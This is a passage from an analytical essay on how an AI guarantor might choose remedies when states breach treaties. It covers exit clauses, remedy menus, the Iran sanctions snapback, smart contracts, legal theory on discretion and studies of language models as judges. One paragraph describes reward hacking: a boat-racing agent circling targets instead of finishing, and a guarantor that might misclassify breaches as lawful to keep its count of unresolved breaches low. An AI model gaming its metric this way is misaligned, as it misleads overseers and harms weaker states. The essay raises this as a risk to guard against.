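An exit clause lets a state leave a treaty without the other parties' consent. If a treaty has no such clause, a state may withdraw under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention only if the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave, and the state must give at least 12 months' notice. A peace or border treaty would rarely imply such a right.

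Many arms treaties allow a state to withdraw when "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. The United States used such a clause to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some states still dispute whether its withdrawal was valid. These clauses usually let the departing state make the decision, so a guarantor could check the notice and the stated reasons without judging whether the events were serious enough.

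The length of notice determines how much protection remains. In the water treaty, a year's notice would protect B's next harvest but not its investment in channels that last thirty years. A could also threaten to leave whenever it wanted a lower price for a release. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre, so that members could respond if an outside state began to catch up. Most of the 86 international agreements he uses for comparison require longer notice. He would leave out the exit clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

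An exit clause would defeat the purpose of a guarantee to Fearon's declining state, because the rising state could give notice as soon as it became strong enough to demand 80 per cent. Under the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, a state that is at war when its withdrawal would take effect stays bound until the war ends. That rule would stop a state from leaving during a war, but not from leaving to start one.

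## Remedies agreed in advance

A and B could avoid much of this uncertainty by writing the remedy into the water treaty. A remedy menu is a list of remedies the parties agree on in advance, with a rule for who picks among them. If the menu covers a breach, the guarantor can apply a listed remedy without turning to the default rules of international law.

### Ways to write the clause

Suppose that A owes 100 units of water each summer, each worth 1 to B. The treaty could deal with a missed release in any of these ways:

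- Under a fixed tariff, A pays 1 for every missing unit. This is easy to apply, but if grain prices double, B's loss doubles and the payment doesn't.
- Under a formula, A pays 1 per missing unit, adjusted for the change in grain prices since signing. The payment then follows B's loss more closely, provided neither state can influence the price index.
- B chooses between having the gates opened and taking 100.
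- A chooses between opening the gates and paying 100.
- In final-offer arbitration, each state proposes a payment and the arbitrator must pick one of the two figures.
- The guarantor establishes the facts, and a human panel named in the treaty decides what A must do.
- B declares each year what the water is worth to it, and A can keep the water by paying that amount.

Giving B the choice works much like compelled performance, while giving it to A works like compensation. Either way, the choice needs a deadline. Otherwise B could wait to see whether it rains, then demand the release if it still needs the water and take the 100 if it doesn't.

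A human panel can handle cases that the agreed schedule of remedies doesn't cover, but it is slow, and a state that expects to lose may refuse to appoint members. A lack of members has disabled the WTO's appeals body. Many arbitration clauses deal with this by letting an outside official, such as the president of the International Court of Justice, fill an empty seat.

### Choosing between two offers

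An arbitrator who tends to split the difference gives both sides a reason to exaggerate. In final-offer arbitration, the arbitrator must choose one side's figure, so an extreme figure will probably lose. American baseball has used this method to settle disputes over players' salaries since 1974.

The method would have changed the claims in Antigua's gambling dispute, in which the arbitrators settled on $21 million a year. If they had been required to pick whichever side's figure was closer to that amount, they would have chosen the American $0.5 million over Antigua's $3.443 billion. Antigua would have had to ask for less than about $41.5 million to beat the American offer.

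The two offers may not converge, though. Suppose A and B think the arbitrator's estimate of B's loss is equally likely to fall anywhere between 60 and 140. In the stable outcome, A offers 60 and B asks for 140, and each wins half the time, so B expects 100. If B lowered its demand to 120, it would win 62.5 per cent of the time but expect only 97.5. If it raised its demand to 160, it would also expect 97.5.

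The offers end up exactly as far apart as the arbitrator's possible estimates. If both states expect a well-informed arbitrator's estimate to fall between 95 and 105, they would offer 95 and 105. States would therefore make moderate claims to a guarantor with good data. But that guarantor could also set the payment at its own estimate, which would usually be more accurate. The advantage of final offers is that A pays a figure that one of the two states proposed, although the guarantor must still estimate B's loss to know which figure is closer.

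### Making B name its price

A declared value spares the guarantor from estimating B's loss, but B has a reason to exaggerate because A has to pay whatever B declares. The treaty can discourage exaggeration by charging B a yearly premium on the declared value, whether or not A takes the water.

Suppose one year in ten is a drought, and in a drought A could save anything from 50 to 250 by keeping the water, with every figure equally likely. In other years it would save 60. The water is worth 100 to B. When B declares a value, it doesn't know whether the next summer will be a drought.

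With no premium, B does best by declaring 175. A then buys the water in 37.5 per cent of droughts, although it would be worth more to A than to B in 75 per cent of them. With a premium of 7.5 per cent, B does best by telling the truth:

1. If B declares 100, A buys when there is a drought and its saving is above 100. The chance of this is 0.1 × 0.75, or 7.5 per cent a year.
2. If B adds 1 to its declaration, it receives 1 more whenever A buys, which is worth 0.075 a year on average.
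3. The higher price also loses B a few sales, but near an honest price that costs B almost nothing, because it values the water about as much as the money.
4. The premium on the extra 1 is 0.075 a year, which cancels the gain.

If B declared less than 100, it would pay a smaller premium, but A could then take the water for less than it is worth to B. So the premium should equal the chance that A would buy at B's true value.

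That chance depends on how much the water is worth to B, which the guarantor doesn't know. The table shows what B would declare at different premiums if that value were 100 or 140.

| Premium | Declaration if the water is worth 100 | Declaration if the water is worth 140 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 175 | 195 |
| 5.5% | 120 | 140 |
| 7.5% | 100 | 120 |

No single rate leads to a truthful declaration in both cases, but a roughly correct one removes most of the exaggeration. B can recover its average premium through a lower price for the treaty, as long as the reduction is the same whatever B declares.

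Denmark once used a cruder version at the entrance to the Baltic. Captains paid a toll on the value they declared for their cargo, and the crown could buy the cargo at that value.

The method works badly for anything a state can't do without. If B were short of cash, it might declare a low value to save on the premium, and A could then buy B's drinking water or a border province at that low price. Premiums suit goods that both states could replace with money.

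### What states put in their treaties

Most treaties contain nothing this elaborate. In *What's Left Out and Why?*, Koremenos (2012) examined a random sample of 234 agreements registered with the United Nations and found that only a third had any provision for punishing a breach.

| Subject | Agreements in the sample | With punishment provisions |
|---|---|---|
| Economics | 103 | 47 (46%) |
| Human rights | 41 | 18 (44%) |
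| Security | 47 | 8 (17%) |
| Environment | 43 | 4 (9%) |
| All | 234 | 77 (33%) |

Other inducements were much rarer. Six agreements offered help to states that struggled to comply, and one offered rewards. The count of agreements with punishments includes some that merely let a member complain to the UN Security Council, so the share that specify what an enforcer should do must be lower.

Provisions for settling disputes are more common. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2020) reports that about half of the agreements in its sample have them. Because these provisions range from friendly negotiations to compulsory adjudication, many would not produce a ruling for a guarantor to enforce.

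States may deliberately leave punishment out of a treaty. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has no punishment provisions, even though a state could gain a great deal by cheating, while a series of coffee export agreements sets out punishments in detail. Koremenos argues that members of treaties like the first understand that punishment may follow and leave it out of the text to keep their options open. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, since states seldom record why they left something out. If it is right, a guarantor that added a fixed punishment to such a treaty would remove discretion that its members meant to keep.

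### The sanctions snapback on Iran

The most ambitious recent attempt at an automatic remedy is the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. In 2015 Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear programme and accept inspections in return for sanctions relief. The Security Council endorsed the deal in Resolution 2231 and attached its text as an annex.

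If Iran broke the deal, Russia or China could have vetoed new sanctions. The resolution reverses the veto by making the Council vote to continue the relief, so that one permanent member can bring the old sanctions back. Sedehi (2026), in *UN Sanctions on Iran*, describes the full procedure:

1. A participant complains to a Joint Commission, which has 15 days to settle the matter.
2. If it fails, the participants' foreign ministers have another 15 days.
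3. The complaining participant can then go to an Advisory Board, which gives a non-binding opinion within 15 days. The Joint Commission has 5 days to consider it.
4. A participant that is still dissatisfied notifies the Security Council of "significant non-performance".
5. Unless the Council votes within 30 days to continue the relief, the old sanctions return.

Only the last two steps are in the resolution's own paragraph on snapback. The others are in the annexed deal.

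The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began reducing its compliance about a year later. On 28 August 2025, Britain, France and Germany notified the Council that Iran was in significant non-performance. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, they had offered to postpone the snapback if Iran resumed talks with the United States, met its obligations to inspectors and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. On 19 September, only four of the Council's fifteen members voted to continue the sanctions relief. A Russian and Chinese proposal to allow six more months failed a week later. The three European states announced that the old sanctions were back in force from 28 September.

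Russia, China and Iran deny that this happened. They argue that the Europeans had no right to notify the Council because they had skipped the earlier steps. The Europeans had opened a complaint in 2020, but Sedehi writes that the Joint Commission never met on it and that the later steps never followed. The three governments also accuse the Europeans of negotiating in bad faith and failing to deliver the economic benefits Iran was due. In their view, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal took effect, and the UN sanctions ended for good.

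The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* records Britain's answer that a participant only has to notify the Council of what it believes to be significant non-performance. This reading fits the resolution's paragraph on snapback more closely. But the earlier steps would have had little point if participants could skip them, and the Europeans had themselves criticised Iran for cutting its compliance without completing them.

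In 2020, the United States claimed that it could still trigger the snapback because the resolution named it as a participant (United Nations, 2020). Most Council members disagreed because the United States had left the deal two years earlier.

The reversed veto did not apply to carrying out the sanctions. The committee that oversees them decides by consensus, so Russia and China can block any decision. By September 2026 it still had no chair, and the two states had rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts. That month they vetoed an American draft to extend the panel's mandate, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). In October they voted against adopting the agenda for a meeting on Iran. At that meeting the head of the UN's nuclear agency said that Iran had still not let inspectors verify 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium,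 according to Anews' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). In December Iran objected to a report by the UN Secretary-General, saying that resolution 2231 no longer existed, according to Tehran Times' *Iran rejects UN Sec. Gen.’s report on expired resolution 2231*.

An AI guarantor with its own power to enforce sanctions would not need the committee. But in September 2025 it would still have had to decide whether a notice sent without the earlier steps was valid, and it could not have compromised, because the sanctions had to either return or expire. The dispute was about procedure, so better monitoring of Iran's centrifuges would not have helped. The drafters could have prevented much of the dispute with one sentence saying whether the earlier steps were compulsory and another naming who would rule on a notice's validity.

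### Treaties written as code

Some writers hope to avoid such disputes by turning the treaty into a program. A blockchain is a record that many computers hold and check together, so no single computer can change it unnoticed. A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that moves digital money when its conditions are met.

In *Fully-automated liberalism?*, Reinsberg (2020) proposed using smart contracts to enforce promises between states. In his main example, each state backs its target for cutting emissions with a deposit. If a state misses its target, the program gives its deposit to people who have planted trees. A government could also use a deposit to bind its successors. If Barack Obama had backed the Paris climate agreement with a deposit, Donald Trump's withdrawal would have sent the money to a fund for projects in poorer countries.

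*Smart treaties* (Lehmann, 2025) examines how this would work in practice, using the example of a non-aggression pact under which an attacker must pay its victim, and finds two main obstacles.

A program can't detect on its own whether one state has attacked another, so it needs an outside source of that information. Reinsberg suggested internet-connected sensors or prediction markets, in which people bet on what has happened. Lehmann replies that sensors can fail, and that whoever controls them becomes the trusted party. A prediction market also needs a trusted party to settle the bets. If the market's own price settles them instead, traders can manipulate the result. Reinsberg accepts that some facts, especially technical ones, will still need a trusted organisation to confirm them.

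The program also can't take money from a state's treasury. Lehmann compares it to a ticket machine, which can give out only what is already inside, so the states must deposit the whole penalty beforehand. States have occasionally made large deposits with a third party. Iran deposited $3.95 billion in 1981 under the Algiers Accords, which ended its hostage crisis with the United States, and Libya deposited $4.6 billion with a Swiss bank in 2003 over the bombing of an airliner (both amounts in 2024 dollars). A blockchain would keep the money outside any state's jurisdiction, but the states would have to hold it in a cryptocurrency, whose price might collapse and leave too little to deter anyone. A hacker who stole the trusted party's digital key could also send the money to either side.

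An AI guarantor could certify a breach if both states trusted it. Deposits would still be awkward if it had no other way to collect. To stop A from keeping the water in a drought, the deposit must exceed 150. If A deposits 160 that could have earned 4 per cent elsewhere, the arrangement costs A 6.4 a year even if it never breaks its promise. After one breach the deposit is gone, so A could keep the water the next summer without paying unless it refilled the account, and no deposit would secure its promise to do so.

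Deposits look even less useful for the largest bargains. In Moorhouse's example, a power that is sure to win the race would gain 5,000 units by leaving the deal. Its deposit would have to be larger, and neither power owns nearly that much when they sign.

### When the code gives the wrong answer

A program carries out its terms even in cases that nobody considered. Reinsberg points out that a fully automatic contract has to cover every possible event in advance, and that states often leave treaties vague or add escape clauses to keep room to adapt. Suppose the water treaty sets a tariff of 1 for each unit that fails to cross the border, and A releases all 100 units after a chemical spill has poisoned them. The gauge shows full delivery, so A owes nothing even though B has lost its crops.

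A famous failure of this kind occurred in 2016 at The DAO (short for decentralised autonomous organisation), an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Its investors had accepted terms under which the code took priority over any description of it. In June, an attacker used a flaw in the code to withdraw cryptocurrency worth about $50 million. On a strict reading of the terms, this may not have been theft, because the code allowed every step.

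Most of the Ethereum community decided that the attack was theft. The fund's rules kept the attacker from spending the money for about four weeks, during which the developers wrote a change to the blockchain that returned the money to the investors. Most users adopted the change, but a minority refused on principle and kept using the old record, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. As Reinsberg notes, the members had not agreed on a rule for dealing with attacks, so people had to improvise a response.

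Many investors were glad to get their money back, and it is hard to argue that the original outcome was better. But the rescue showed that a large enough group could undo a result the code was meant to make final. Lehmann treats this as a reason for states to worry about who runs a blockchain. A small state relying on an automatic payment from a powerful state would want to know whether that state's allies could reverse it.

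A and B could therefore agree on the override when they sign. For example, the guarantor could hold any large payment for 30 days, and a named panel could stop it during that time if the program had clearly misfired. The panel would then handle the poisoned water case. The parties could limit the panel's power to cases the menu doesn't cover, so A couldn't use the panel to escape an ordinary tariff.

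### Unequal power over the menu

States negotiate remedies with unequal bargaining power, and the weaker one may accept less than its loss. If B has no other source of water, it may accept a tariff of 70 for a loss of 100. A would still release the water in normal years, when keeping it saves only 60. In a drought, A would keep the water and pay the tariff, leaving B 30 short. With one drought in ten years, B would lose an average of 3 a year.

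Forbidding such a tariff might do little for B, because A could insist on full compensation and charge 3 a year more for the treaty. The choice of permitted remedies matters more when it changes what A does. At a tariff of 50, A would keep the water every summer, which would save A 60 and cost B 100. Both states could gain if the tariff were higher and B paid more for the treaty. But they may not reach that deal if they compensate each other with concessions that neither can adjust in small steps.

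The same terms can favor one side. If a clause lets an injured state suspend trade worth as much as its loss, a large economy can make a credible threat. Antigua, a much smaller economy, had roughly this right against the United States and could hardly use it. A fixed payment would serve a small state better, if the guarantor can collect it.

The strongest states may not accept any menu with serious consequences. Reinsberg expects them to stay out of automatic enforcement or make only shallow promises, because they have the most to lose from guaranteed punishment. He also warns that the people who build such systems tend to fix the rules with little input from users. If a guarantor came with a standard menu, a small state with few lawyers would probably sign it unchanged, so whoever drafted the menu would have a lot of influence over treaties they had no part in.

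### Defaults that make the parties speak

When the treaty has no menu of remedies, the guarantor falls back on a default. Legal scholars used to think a default should be whatever most parties would have chosen, since this saves them the trouble of writing it down. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner argued that the law should sometimes choose a default the parties don't want. This "penalty default" is meant to make the parties, or the one who knows more, bring up the subject before signing.

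One of their examples is the English case of *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). A mill stood idle because a carrier delivered a broken shaft late, and the court refused to make the carrier pay for the lost profits because the carrier could not have foreseen them. Under that rule, a miller who will lose a great deal from a delay has to tell the carrier, who can then take more care or charge more. Another example is American sales law, under which courts supply a reasonable price if a contract omits one but won't enforce a contract that omits the quantity. The parties can state a quantity far more easily than a court can guess it. Eric Posner later disputed that contract law contains penalty defaults, since these rules may have other explanations. A guarantor's founders could still adopt penalty defaults on purpose.

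Suppose A knows that one summer in ten is a drought, and B doesn't. If the default excuses A in droughts, A has a reason to keep quiet, and B will lose an average of 10 a year that it didn't expect. If the default requires A to release the water whatever the cost, A can save an average of 5 a year by proposing a clause that lets it pay 100 in droughts instead. B has little reason to refuse, and it learns about the droughts when they discuss the clause.

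This works only if the default hurts the state that has the information. If A's officials had never studied the rainfall, the harsh default would just leave A worse off in dry years. A harsh default also can't help when both states know about droughts and have already failed to agree. If one of them strongly dislikes the default, it might then stop them from signing at all.

A guarantor could refuse to enforce any treaty that leaves the remedy blank, much as American courts refuse to enforce a contract that states no quantity. Some states leave punishment out on purpose, so the form could offer "no agreed remedy" as an option. Members of an arms treaty who chose it would know that the guarantor would report a breach to all of them and let them decide how to respond.

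## Whether choosing remedies requires substantive judgment

A good menu settles most breaches before they happen, but no menu covers everything, and many treaties will have none. The guarantor then has to find a remedy somewhere. If it relies on its own view of what is good or fair, it is making a substantive judgment, which its founders built it to avoid. The worry can be set out as an argument in four steps:

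1. Finding a breach does not fix what follows from it.
2. The guarantor has to respond somehow, because doing nothing is also a response.
3. The possible responses differ in who bears which loss.
4. To rank them, the guarantor therefore needs a view of what performance is worth or what is fair.

If all four claims are true, nobody can enforce a treaty without making some policy. Each is partly right, but some don't hold for treaties whose drafters planned ahead.

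### Whether a right is separate from its remedy

Daryl Levinson, an American legal scholar, argued in 1999 that judges define a right with its remedy in mind, rather than defining the right first and then looking for a remedy, because a right's value depends entirely on what happens when someone violates it. He called this remedial equilibration. Suppose the only remedy for an illegal police search is to exclude the evidence, which may let a guilty person go free. Judges who dislike that result can avoid it by deciding that the search was legal.

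On this view, B had a right to open gates, or to 100, or to whatever else the guarantor would give it, rather than a plain right to water that left the remedy for a breach undecided. Once the guarantor knew exactly what B's right was, it would also know the remedy.

But this only moves the guarantor's substantive judgment to an earlier step. If the treaty names no remedy, it has left the right itself incompletely defined, and the guarantor must finish defining it before deciding what B has lost.

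Ordinary legal practice also suggests that a right doesn't determine its remedy. When an American government takes someone's land for a road, it has to pay them. But *On the Rightful Deprivation of Rights* points out that people get nothing when the government has a strong enough reason to override their right to free speech or equal protection. The article calls this difference an anomaly, since the government justifiably overrides a right in both cases.

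Levinson's idea is more useful as a warning. Suppose A delivers 97 of the 100 units it owes. If the penalty is 3, the guarantor will probably record a small breach. If the penalty is a flat 500, a guarantor that thinks this excessive might decide that 97 units is close enough to count as performance. Coenen notes in *Right-Remedy Equilibration and the Asymmetric Entrenchment of Legal Entitlements* that a claimant has to meet every procedural, substantive and remedial condition. The guarantor could therefore defeat B's claim by tightening any one of them.

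The founders could have a separate system look for breaches without access to the remedy clauses. But a remedy clause is sometimes good evidence of what a duty means, and that system would be missing it. For example, a penalty of 1 for each missing unit suggests that the parties cared about every unit.

### Doing nothing

If the guarantor does nothing in a drought, A keeps the water and B loses 100, so in that sense inaction is a response. But an enforcer with no authority to act hasn't chosen this result, just as a court without jurisdiction doesn't choose who wins. If A and B allow the guarantor to use only the remedies on their list, it is following their instructions when it doesn't respond to a breach the list doesn't cover.

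That defence depends on what B gave up to have a guarantor. If B gave up its right to retaliate, and the guarantor ignores A's breach but stops B from closing its ports, the guarantor is protecting A. To stand aside, it would have to let B use the countermeasures that international law allows.

In the drought case, the responses differ in who bears the loss. Opening the gates costs A 50 more than paying compensation, and B is equally well off either way. If B paid 80 for this summer's water, a refund costs A 80 and leaves B 20 short. Inaction leaves the whole loss with B.

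These differences matter much less if A and B knew the response when they signed, because the treaty's terms would reflect it. A guarantor that publishes its default responses before states sign is therefore in a much better position than one that takes over an old treaty, whose parties couldn't have taken those responses into account.

### Weak and strong discretion

In practice, a guarantor choosing a remedy would do four different things: find facts, interpret what the parties intended, put a value on losses and judge what is right. The last step of the argument treats every choice of remedy as a judgment about worth or fairness, but only the fourth task is plainly a substantive judgment. The question is how far the guarantor can choose remedies using only the first three.

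The philosopher H. L. A. Hart explained in 1961 why rules cannot settle every case. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly covers an ordinary car, but may or may not cover an electric toy car. General words have clear cases and doubtful ones, which Hart called the open texture of language, and nobody who drafts a rule can foresee all the doubtful ones. He thought a judge has to choose in those cases, and so makes a little new law.

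Ronald Dworkin replied in 1967 that "discretion" can mean different things. If a lieutenant orders a sergeant to pick his five most experienced men for a patrol, the sergeant has to use judgment, but the order sets the standard. Dworkin called this weak discretion, a term he also used for an official's authority to make a decision that nobody can overturn. If the sergeant may pick any five men, he has strong discretion, because the order sets no standard for his choice.

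A treaty gives the guarantor weak discretion if it requires saving B's harvest at the lowest cost to A, and strong discretion if it allows "any remedy it thinks fit". If the treaty doesn't specify how to choose a remedy, the guarantor's discretion depends largely on whether it may use the International Law Commission's rules. Those rules would give it weak discretion, because even a vague phrase such as "out of all proportion" specifies what to compare.

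Dworkin denied that judges have strong discretion even in hard cases, arguing that legal principles still bind them when the rules run out. On his account, judges discover what the law already requires by finding the principles that best justify it as a whole, which takes moral argument about justice. Hart thought that judges make new law where the rules stop. A guarantor that followed either account would need views about fairness.

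The difference still matters to A, who can argue on appeal that the guarantor misapplied the standard if its discretion is weak, but not if its discretion is strong, because then no standard governs the choice.

### How far intentions and values go

A guarantor could avoid some hard choices by using the rest of the agreement to infer what the parties wanted. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, tested how well this works for private contracts. They took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, and asked people and language models to predict it from the remaining text and a situation in which it would apply. Ordinary people were right about half the time, twice as often as chance. Experienced lawyers were right 59 per cent of the time, and language models 88 per cent. Models also did well at predicting hidden terms in 119 other contracts.

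Arbel and Hoffman conclude that true gaps in contracts are rarer than scholars have assumed. They estimate that about two thirds of the models' success came from general expectations about how such deals work, and only a third from the particular wording. When the parties had chosen an unusual term, the models were right about 60 per cent of the time. The overall result is impressive, but treaties are probably harder, because there are very few for sharing a river or limiting AI, compared with thousands of contracts for the sale of bottles.

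The experiment also used terms the parties had agreed on. Arbel and Hoffman accept that when people leave a term out because they couldn't agree on it, there is no agreement to recover. If Koremenos is right that states often omit punishment on purpose, many missing remedies are gaps of this kind.

Valuing losses accurately doesn't settle what to do about them either. In *The AI's Philosophy of Contract*, Rizner describes 158,388 decisions in which five AI systems advised someone whether to break a contract for a more profitable deal, when damages would fully compensate the other side. Every model correctly calculated when breaking the contract would become profitable, at about $2,001. Yet in the basic version, GPT-5 recommended breach every time, Gemini Pro 71.3 per cent of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9 per cent. Adding a clause that fixed the damages in advance increased recommendations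 to breach by an average of 8.9 percentage points.

The experiment comes close to isolating the last step of the argument, because the models had the same facts and made the same calculation but still disagreed about whether to keep the promise. However, they were advising a client rather than judging a dispute, and Rizner works for a company that sells legal software.

The table sorts the main remedial decisions by the kind of judgment each needs.

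| Decision | Mainly needs | Where a view of fairness can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Did A shut the gates? | Facts | Hardly anywhere |
| Does the treaty cover droughts? | The parties' will | If they never considered droughts, or disagreed about them |
| How much did B lose? | Facts and valuation | In choosing which losses count |
| What would A have done if it had complied? | Facts and the parties' will | If A could have complied in several ways |
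| Must A open the gates or pay? | The parties' will, then the default rules | In deciding when a burden is out of proportion |
| How large should a penalty be? | Judging what is right, unless the treaty sets an amount or a purpose | In choosing between harm, gain and fault as the measure |
| Does an emergency excuse A? | Facts | In deciding how much A may have contributed to it |
| Has B released A? | Facts and the parties' will | In deciding whose consent counts |
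| Did B sign under coercion? | Facts | In choosing a baseline |

Most entries in the last column involve choosing a standard, which someone needs to do only once. If the founders decide that only crop losses count, the guarantor can apply that standard every dry summer without asking again whether it is fair.

### The regress of defaults

Suppose the treaty makes A pay 1 for each missing unit of water. If a breach doesn't fit this tariff, the guarantor must make A compensate B for its loss. If nobody can measure the loss, the guarantor must make A refund the price. But B may have paid with a fishing concession that A has already used up, so the treaty needs another default and a rule for deciding which default applies. Someone then has to interpret that rule. Arbel and Hoffman quote the legal scholar David Charny: "no text can completely specify its own means of interpretation."

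The parties can stop the regress with a catch-all clause providing that the guarantor will do nothing in every other case. The treaty then covers every case by definition, but the clause can't reflect most of the differences between the cases it covers. The parties can make it sensitive to those differences by using words such as "reasonable", which bring back open texture.

Ordinary contracts also have gaps, and mostly work anyway. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a seemingly complete promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The promise doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. People leave such things out because they can't imagine every event, because drafting is expensive, or because they couldn't prove the event to a court. Sometimes they leave a gap on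 purpose, expecting a third party with better information to fill it later.

The peas contract works because law and culture supply the missing terms, such as that the buyer need not pay for rotten peas. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose building AI that can use these outside norms to fill in incomplete instructions, as people do.

Relying on norms the parties already share, instead of its own opinions, is the most promising way for a guarantor to end the regress. The International Law Commission's rules on reparation are one source of such norms. But states share fewer norms than a farmer and a grocer do, and experts disagree about some of the important ones. Pauwelyn would protect treaty rights with a property rule, under which a state needs the other party's consent to depart from its obligations, while Posner and Sykes would let a state breach if it pays compensation. A guarantor that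 looked to outside norms would find both views and need a reason to choose one.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield are mainly concerned with a second incomplete text, the instructions that designers give to an AI system. OpenAI once rewarded a system for scoring points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to circle around the targets without finishing the race. Even if a treaty were perfectly clear, a guarantor that its founders rewarded for keeping the number of unresolved breaches low might learn to classify awkward cases as lawful, or to press weak states into releasing strong ones.

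The founders also cannot avoid the problem by telling the guarantor to minimise total losses. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that any coherent measure of social welfare needs a collective judgment about which values to pursue. To add A's losses to B's, someone has to decide how much a thirsty town in A counts against a ruined farm in B.

### Experiments on AI judges

Several groups have tested how language models handle rules and discretion. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to repeat an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges. The model decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. Posner and Saran varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent.

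In one experiment, precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions but sympathy did not, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (Posner and Saran, 2025), a summary that the AI model Claude wrote and Posner and Saran edited. Judges showed the opposite pattern, while law students who had taken part in the same experiment behaved like the model. Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o less rigid by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and even by telling it to consider sympathy. It acknowledged the sympathetic facts but dismissed them as legally irrelevant.

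A follow-up compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges on which place's law applied in a case about a passenger hurt in a car accident. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* reports that the researchers varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the judge had to apply a rule or a standard. A rule might choose the law of the place where the accident happened, while a standard might ask which place has the closest connection to the case. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that the human judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal errors.

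The perfect score is less decisive for standards than for rules. The experiment counted every departure from the law as an error, but a standard gives judges some discretion, and a judge who reached an unusual result may have been exercising it.

Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, compared how three models, ordinary people, and legal professionals (including judges) balance rules against fairness, using six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the legal rules when told to do justice, whereas people balanced the two. Asking the models to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do made them somewhat less rigid, unlike in the GPT-4o experiment, but they remained far more rigid than people.

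If a treaty requires a guarantor to restore what B lost unless the burden on A is out of all proportion, the guarantor must follow a rule and weigh fairness in the same decision. A guarantor like these models might apply the rule and barely consider the exception, or treat the exception as permission to ignore the rule.

These models are now fairly old, and a newer test gives a better impression. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JusticeAxis*, collected 256 real criminal cases from 18 countries. For each case, lawyers wrote out the court's actual judgment and two bad ones, one that applied the statute without regard to the circumstances and one that relied on unsupported legal grounds. The design follows Dworkin's picture of discretion as a space inside a belt of restrictions, where a judge can err by breaking the restrictions or by not using the discretion they leave. For 128 of the cases,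 the researchers checked which of the three judgments each model's outcome was closest to.

| Model | Court's judgment | Rigid judgment | Unsupported judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 93.8% | 5.5% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.4% | 11.7% | 3.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.7% | 14.8% | 30.5% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34.4% | 20.3% | 45.3% |

GPT-5.6 missed only 8 cases, and in 7 of them it was too rigid. The smaller models more often invented grounds. Tu and colleagues also gave Qwen a set of tools that included lessons from past cases, which raised its share of correct outcomes to 85.2 per cent. When they removed the lessons about circumstances, a larger share of its mistakes came from being too rigid. This suggests that a model can learn something like good discretion from past rulings. That would help with trade disputes, where there are many rulings, but much less with the first breach of a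 new kind of AI treaty. The test also measures agreement with courts, whose rulings are sometimes unjust.

Sentencing is the closest parallel to choosing the size of a penalty. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared models' sentences with the average sentence that judges gave in the same cases. Every model was closer to that average than the judges were. The paper treats this as a sign of accuracy, while accepting that nobody knows the correct sentence. But a sentence can match the average and still be wrong. If three judges give 2, 4 and 9 years, a model that gives 5 years matches the average exactly, even if the judge who gave 2 years was right. If judges as a whole are too harsh, the model will be too harsh as well, and more consistently than they are.

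Good legal style can also hide poor reasoning. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) tested models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They averaged 72 per cent for factual correctness but under 40 per cent for legal reasoning, though some of their rulings looked professional at first glance. A second model that graded the answers often disagreed with the human examiners, which is a reason not to rely on one AI to check another. The models tested included GPT-4.1, and current models would probably do much better.

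The evidence suggests that models apply clear rules very well and that the best models are getting better at using discretion. It doesn't show that they are neutral, because even consistently ignoring hardship reflects a judgment about whether hardship should count.

### A mechanical default

The simplest reply to the argument is that the guarantor could follow a rule that leaves it nothing to weigh. For example, it could compel performance whenever performance is possible, and otherwise make the state in breach pay the market value of the loss. States would know the rule when they signed, and could adjust the price or write a different rule into the agreement.

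This leaves most substantive judgment to whoever writes the rule rather than to the guarantor. Even in Lehmann's treaty on a blockchain, the states first have to negotiate the penalty, which he expects to be difficult because they must balance costs and benefits for everyone involved. Leaving that judgment to the states seems acceptable, since governments have a mandate to make policy and the guarantor doesn't. But the rule sometimes produces bad results. In a drought, it wastes 50 whenever A and B fail to agree on a release.

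A lottery would be even more mechanical. The guarantor could toss a coin to decide whether to open the gates or make A pay 100. In a drought this would cost A 125 on average, and B would be fully compensated either way. The guarantor would not need to rank the two remedies, so the last step of the argument is too strong. But someone has to decide which options the lottery includes. If inaction were a third, equally likely option, B would receive only about 67 on average.

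### Consent to discretion

States could instead agree to let the guarantor choose whatever remedy it finds fair. The International Court of Justice can already decide a case based on fairness instead of law if both parties agree, but it has never done so. States seem to dislike handing over that much control, even to judges they helped elect.

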